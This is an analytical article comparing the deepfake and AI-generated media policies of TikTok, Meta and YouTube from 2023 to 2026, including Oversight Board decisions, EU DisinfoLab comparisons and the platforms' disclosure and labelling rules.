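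TikTok announced the global launch of its deepfake detection tool on 20 November 2026 and is introducing it gradually. Kitson (2026) explains in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* that users verify their identity through an outside service and are then notified about suspicious videos or accounts. Users must report these to TikTok's staff, who investigate and decide whether they break a rule.

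That decision will not always be the one the person wants. The tool looks for likenesses used without consent, but for public figures, TikTok's rules on ordinary posts don't depend on consent. A politician may use the tool to find an unauthorised AI spoof, report it, and learn that the spoof is allowed.

Kitson describes the tool as being for politicians and government officials. CP24 says it is also for accounts with large followings, and Hutchinson presents it as protection for creators. TikTok itself emphasized elections, and Italy, France and Greece are among the countries that vote in 2027.

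An ordinary person with few followers belongs to none of these groups. TikTok's rules protect private people more than public figures, but enforcement depends heavily on someone noticing the fake and establishing that the person did not consent. The schoolteacher in the AI dance video would still have to come across it by chance or hear about it from a pupil.

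## How the rules compared with Meta's and YouTube's, and how they were received

Many fakes that TikTok banned in April 2023 could stay on Facebook or YouTube. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned deepfake videos of people speaking, and YouTube banned doctored content that might do very serious harm. Neither company required ordinary users to label AI content, and neither banned AI imitations of private people as such.

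### The rival rules in March 2023

Meta (2020) removed a manipulated video only if AI had made or altered it, it was likely to mislead an average person, and it showed someone saying words they had not said. Meta exempted parody, satire, and videos edited only to cut or reorder someone's words. The rule did not cover photos, audio clips, or deepfakes that fabricated a person's actions but not their words.

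Meta's rule was carelessly drafted. Meta plainly meant it to apply only to videos made by AI, but read literally, it applied when viewers wrongly believed that AI had made a video, which is the reverse of how a deepfake deceives people.

The text of Meta's policy on AI-manipulated content dates from 18 November 2020 and was still in force when TikTok published its own rules. *Platforms' Policies on AI-Manipulated and Generated Misinformation* (Miguel, 2023), a comparison for the non-profit EU DisinfoLab, found that Facebook had updated its misinformation policy in July 2023 but had not changed its 2020 position on AI-manipulated content.

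YouTube banned content that someone had "technically manipulated or doctored" in a way that misled users and might pose "a serious risk of egregious harm". Clips merely taken out of context usually did not count. YouTube's examples included a video that made a government official appear to be dead, and mistranslated subtitles that inflamed geopolitical tensions. The rule did not mention AI, so it applied to both deepfakes and ordinary edits.

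This wording comes from a copy of YouTube's policy made in November 2025. It almost certainly applied in March 2023 too, because Miguel described the rule in nearly the same terms that September and found only one change to YouTube's misinformation policy that year, which concerned political advertising.

Meta and YouTube could also act against a fake under other rules, such as those on harassment and impersonation. On Facebook and Instagram, outside fact-checkers could rate a post false, and Meta would then label it, show it to fewer people and stop it from earning money. YouTube kept some borderline videos out of its recommendations. A fake that fell outside the rules on manipulated media could still lose much of its audience.

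| | TikTok, April 2023 | Meta, March 2023 | YouTube, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Undisclosed realistic AI scene, banned AI likeness, or misleading edit | AI video of someone saying words they did not say | Doctored content that misleads users |
| Media covered | Video, images and audio | Video only | Any uploaded content, with or without AI |
| Harm test | None for scenes and likenesses; unclear for misleading edits | None, but the video must be likely to mislead an average person | Serious risk of egregious harm |
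| Disclosure duty | Yes, for realistic scenes | None | None |
| Protection of private people | No AI likeness of private adults or anyone under 18 | General rules only, such as those on harassment | General rules only, such as those on harassment |
| Exceptions | Public figures in artistic or educational content, within limits | Parody, satire, and cutting or reordering words | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic content with context; satire of misinformation |

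### Five cases under the three sets of rules

In the week TikTok published its rules, fake AI images of Donald Trump being arrested appeared online. Hypertext, a South African technology site, mentioned them in its report on the guidelines. From 21 April, anyone who posted such an image on TikTok without a disclosure broke the rules. Meta's deepfake rule did not apply because it covered only video, but a fact-checker's rating could lead Meta to label the image and reduce its reach. YouTube's treatment of a video containing the image depended on the likely harm. A moderator might have thought that a former president's fake arrest could start a riot, but would probably not have thought so about an actor's.

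The largest difference concerned private people. TikTok banned users from posting, say, an AI video of a neighbour dancing, even if it was harmless and clearly labelled. Meta and YouTube would have left that video up, since it misled nobody and did no serious harm.

TikTok, Meta and YouTube all allowed a labelled AI video of a celebrity dancing, provided it broke no other rule, such as the one on copyright. Without the label, it broke only TikTok's rules. Meta's rule covered videos that made people appear to say things they hadn't said, and YouTube's covered videos that risked egregious harm, which a fake dance is very unlikely to cause.

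TikTok's rules also banned any clip in which a politician's cloned voice endorsed a candidate, even if the clip was labeled. On Facebook, Meta's rule applied if the creator had dubbed the voice onto footage so that the politician convincingly seemed to be speaking, but probably not if the same recording played over a photograph. YouTube would have had to decide whether a false endorsement posed a serious risk of egregious harm, and its published examples don't resolve that question.

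The last case is a speech slowed down without AI to make a politician sound drunk. TikTok banned edits that might mislead people about real events, although it was unclear whether the edit also had to cause significant harm. Meta's rule did not apply because the edit did not use AI. YouTube's rule covered this kind of editing, but the clip probably would not have met its threshold for harm.

TikTok was therefore at least as strict as its rivals in all five cases, but Meta could be stricter about a fake with a label that few people noticed. If a convincing AI video showed a minister confessing to a crime, and the word "altered" appeared at the end of a long caption, the creator had arguably met TikTok's disclosure duty, and TikTok's rule on endorsements did not cover a confession. Meta's test was whether the video would mislead an average person, and a label that most viewers never saw would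 not have prevented that.

### The response to TikTok's rules

Journalists mostly treated the synthetic media section as the main news in the guidelines. The Verge's report, which the blog Tecknowloggy reposted, called the bulk of the guidelines "unchanged and unsurprising" but picked out the section on AI deepfakes as newly expanded. Popular Science thought the section was perhaps the most noticeable addition, and PetaPixel headlined its report *TikTok’s New Guidelines Say AI-Generated Media Must be Disclosed* (2023). The Associated Press's headline mentioned Western pressure on TikTok instead. These reports don't show whether journalists thought the rules were any good.

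One article (Nordot, 2023) checked a well-known account, @deeptomcruise, against the disclosure rule. The account had posted deepfakes of the actor Tom Cruise that confused many viewers, and at the time nothing indicated that they were fake. It had since added "parody" to its profile, but its captions still included none of TikTok's suggested terms. The article called those terms mandatory, though TikTok had offered them only as examples. Even so, a word in the profile was probably not enough, because people watching a video in their feed do not see it.

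Named researchers, campaign groups and legislators seem to have said very little about the synthetic media section when it appeared. Popular Science quoted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, on the threatened TikTok ban, which the group opposed in favour of a general data privacy law. That statement was published before the new guidelines, so it does not show what the group thought of them.

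Researchers took more interest later in the year. The European Digital Media Observatory's report *Platform responsibility legitimacy building and harmful social media content* (2023) used the development of TikTok's guidelines on harmful content as one of two examples of how platforms respond to demands for accountability. Miguel's comparison, from the same month, dealt directly with the AI rules.

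### EU DisinfoLab's comparison

Miguel compared the published policies of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, recording how each platform defined manipulated or AI-generated content, which uses it allowed, and whether it labelled, demoted, demonetised or removed such content. The comparison did not assess how well the companies enforced their policies.

The summary grid makes the platforms look more alike than they were. When a company had no AI rule, Miguel counted any general rule that might apply. All five platforms therefore appear to prohibit some AI content, even though Instagram's and YouTube's misinformation policies did not mention AI.

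Miguel's main finding was that the platforms' definitions differed. Only Facebook and TikTok referred directly to artificial intelligence in their policies against disinformation, while TikTok and X used the term "synthetic media". Only TikTok and X gave users some responsibility for labelling or removing such content. Three companies had updated their misinformation policies in 2023, but only TikTok used the update to address generative AI in more depth. Miguel also cited TikTok's ban on AI likenesses of young people as a sign that platforms were paying attention to minors, "at least on paper".

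Some of Miguel's criticisms also applied to TikTok. The platforms tended to overlook AI-written text and did not distinguish between altering real material and generating something new. Miguel also objected that judging whether content misleads people is subjective, and that uploaders can exploit this by claiming their post is satire. That objection is stronger against Meta's rule than against TikTok's disclosure duty, which depended on whether a scene looked real. Moderators can disagree about that too, but can judge it without guessing what viewers will believe.

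By June 2024 the definitions were "moving towards harmonisation", according to Miguel's updated comparison, since Meta, YouTube and TikTok all now referred to AI-generated content or generative AI. But Miguel (2024) was not very impressed, because most of the changes were minor additions to existing policies, X had announced none, and the platforms still left much of the labelling to users and AI companies.

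### YouTube's disclosure rule

YouTube's disclosure requirement was the closest to TikTok's. YouTube announced it in November 2023 and introduced the disclosure tool on 18 March 2024, almost a year after TikTok published its rules. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* applied the requirement to content that viewers could easily mistake for "a real person, place, scene, or event", which is similar to TikTok's definition of a realistic scene.

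YouTube gave creators much more guidance. According to an April 2026 copy of YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, creators must disclose a video that makes it look as if a real person has been arrested, but not a beauty filter or a colour adjustment. They must disclose a clone of someone else's voice, but not a clone of their own used for a voiceover. They must also disclose meaningful changes to footage of a real place, which probably settles the case of the street with its parked cars removed, where TikTok's wording was unclear. The rule covers realistic alterations made with any editing tool, not just AI.

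YouTube's penalties are milder than TikTok's were on paper. YouTube may add a label that the creator cannot remove, and it may remove content or suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme only if they consistently fail to disclose. At first, most labels appeared only in the expanded description, where viewers could easily miss them.

In May 2026, YouTube moved its label for realistic AI content to directly below long videos and onto the picture itself in Shorts, its short-video format (*Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026). YouTube also began labelling videos automatically when it detected significant photorealistic AI use that the creator had not declared. Creators can correct a mistaken label, except in a few cases, such as videos made with YouTube's own AI tools.

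### The altered Biden video and Meta's move to labels

Meta's rule proved inadequate in a public case involving a video much like the slowed-down speech. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest. Someone had looped the footage to make it look as if he was touching her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile. Meta left the post up, and another user appealed to the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions.

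In February 2024 the Board agreed that the clip did not break the rule. Nobody had used AI, the clip showed Biden doing something rather than saying something, and the obvious loop was unlikely to fool an average viewer. But the Board called the rule itself "incoherent". It wanted Meta to cover audio, cover media showing people doing things they had not done, and stop distinguishing between AI and other editing methods. The Board also asked Meta to define the harms it was trying to prevent, and to label misleading media instead of removing it when it broke no other rule.

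The Board's advice only partly supported TikTok's approach. TikTok's rules already covered audio and footage of people doing things they never did, and they relied heavily on disclosure. But its bans on using people's likenesses applied only to AI content and could require removal even when the content did no harm, so the Board's reasoning counts against them too. A private person whose face appears in a crude but convincing edit has much the same complaint whether or not the editor used AI. The Board's preference for labels is less persuasive for private people, because labels do little to protect them.

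Meta accepted much of the advice, agreeing in *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media* (2024) that transparency and added context were now the better way to deal with such content. In May 2024 it began putting "Made with AI" labels on video, audio and images when it detected industry-standard signals of AI or users disclosed that the content was AI-generated. In July it stopped removing content solely under its manipulated video rule. Loyola University Chicago traced the same shift through successive versions of Meta's misinformation policy, which gradually dropped references to removing AI-generated misinformation.

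Miguel thought this might be a step backward, because Meta's other policies might not cover every harm a deepfake can do. The concern is reasonable, since a convincing fake speech that broke Meta's old rule could now stay up with a label. TikTok's removal policy was diverging from Meta's, and its May 2024 rewrite banned misleading content that falsely attributed opinions on public issues to public figures.

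### Meta's rules in 2026

Meta also came to require disclosure from ordinary users, though it started with political advertisers. In November 2023, it announced that they would have to declare realistic fake people and events, as Miguel recorded in an update that month. By August 2026, Meta required all users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic audio that they had digitally created or altered. It could penalise those who didn't, and could add a stronger label to content that might mislead people about a matter of public importance. Still images remained exempt. An April 2026 Meta help page gave a picture of someone riding a bull as an example of content that needed no label.

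The Oversight Board still found these rules inadequate. Its decision of 17 September 2026, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, concerned a realistic deepfake in which a Scottish councillor seemed to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor had reported the video, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case. Meta then decided that it did not even need an AI label. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. A majority thought that if it had not been hate speech, it should have stayed up with a "High Risk" label.

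TikTok's 2023 rules would have banned the video because it showed a realistic AI-generated scene without disclosing it. Moderators would not have needed to decide whether the video was hate speech or whether a local councillor was a public figure.

On 2 December 2026 Meta extended its labelling rule to images. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that users must now label photorealistic still images as well as realistic video and audio. Clearly stylised work and posts with minimal AI edits are exempt. If Meta detects a realistic AI post without the required label, it can stop recommending the post, leaving it visible mainly to existing followers. Hutchinson's *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026) says that creators can make the post eligible again by adding the label or asking for a review. Repeat offenders risk restrictions on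 their whole profile or Page.

The new duty works only if Meta enforces it. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) doubted that Meta would, citing its repeated failure to remove realistic AI videos of abuse.

### Whether TikTok influenced its rivals

Facebook and TikTok now both require a label on an AI image of an arrest that never happened, and YouTube requires disclosure when a video shows the same thing. TikTok had a general disclosure requirement before Meta or YouTube, but they did not necessarily copy it. Meta attributed its 2024 change to the Oversight Board's advice, and YouTube said its community valued transparency.

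Meta, Google and TikTok faced many of the same pressures. In June 2023 the EU asked signatories of its disinformation code, including all three companies, to label AI-generated content. All three joined a pledge against election deepfakes in February 2024 and were working with the same technical standard for identifying AI files. Meta and Google might well have adopted similar labels even if TikTok had never rewritten its guidelines. TikTok's example may have made requiring disclosure look more practical, but neither rival seems to have said so.

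Meta and YouTube did not follow TikTok in banning all AI likenesses of private adults. YouTube instead planned to let people request the removal of AI content that imitated their face or voice. In May 2024, TikTok narrowed its ban to likenesses used without permission.
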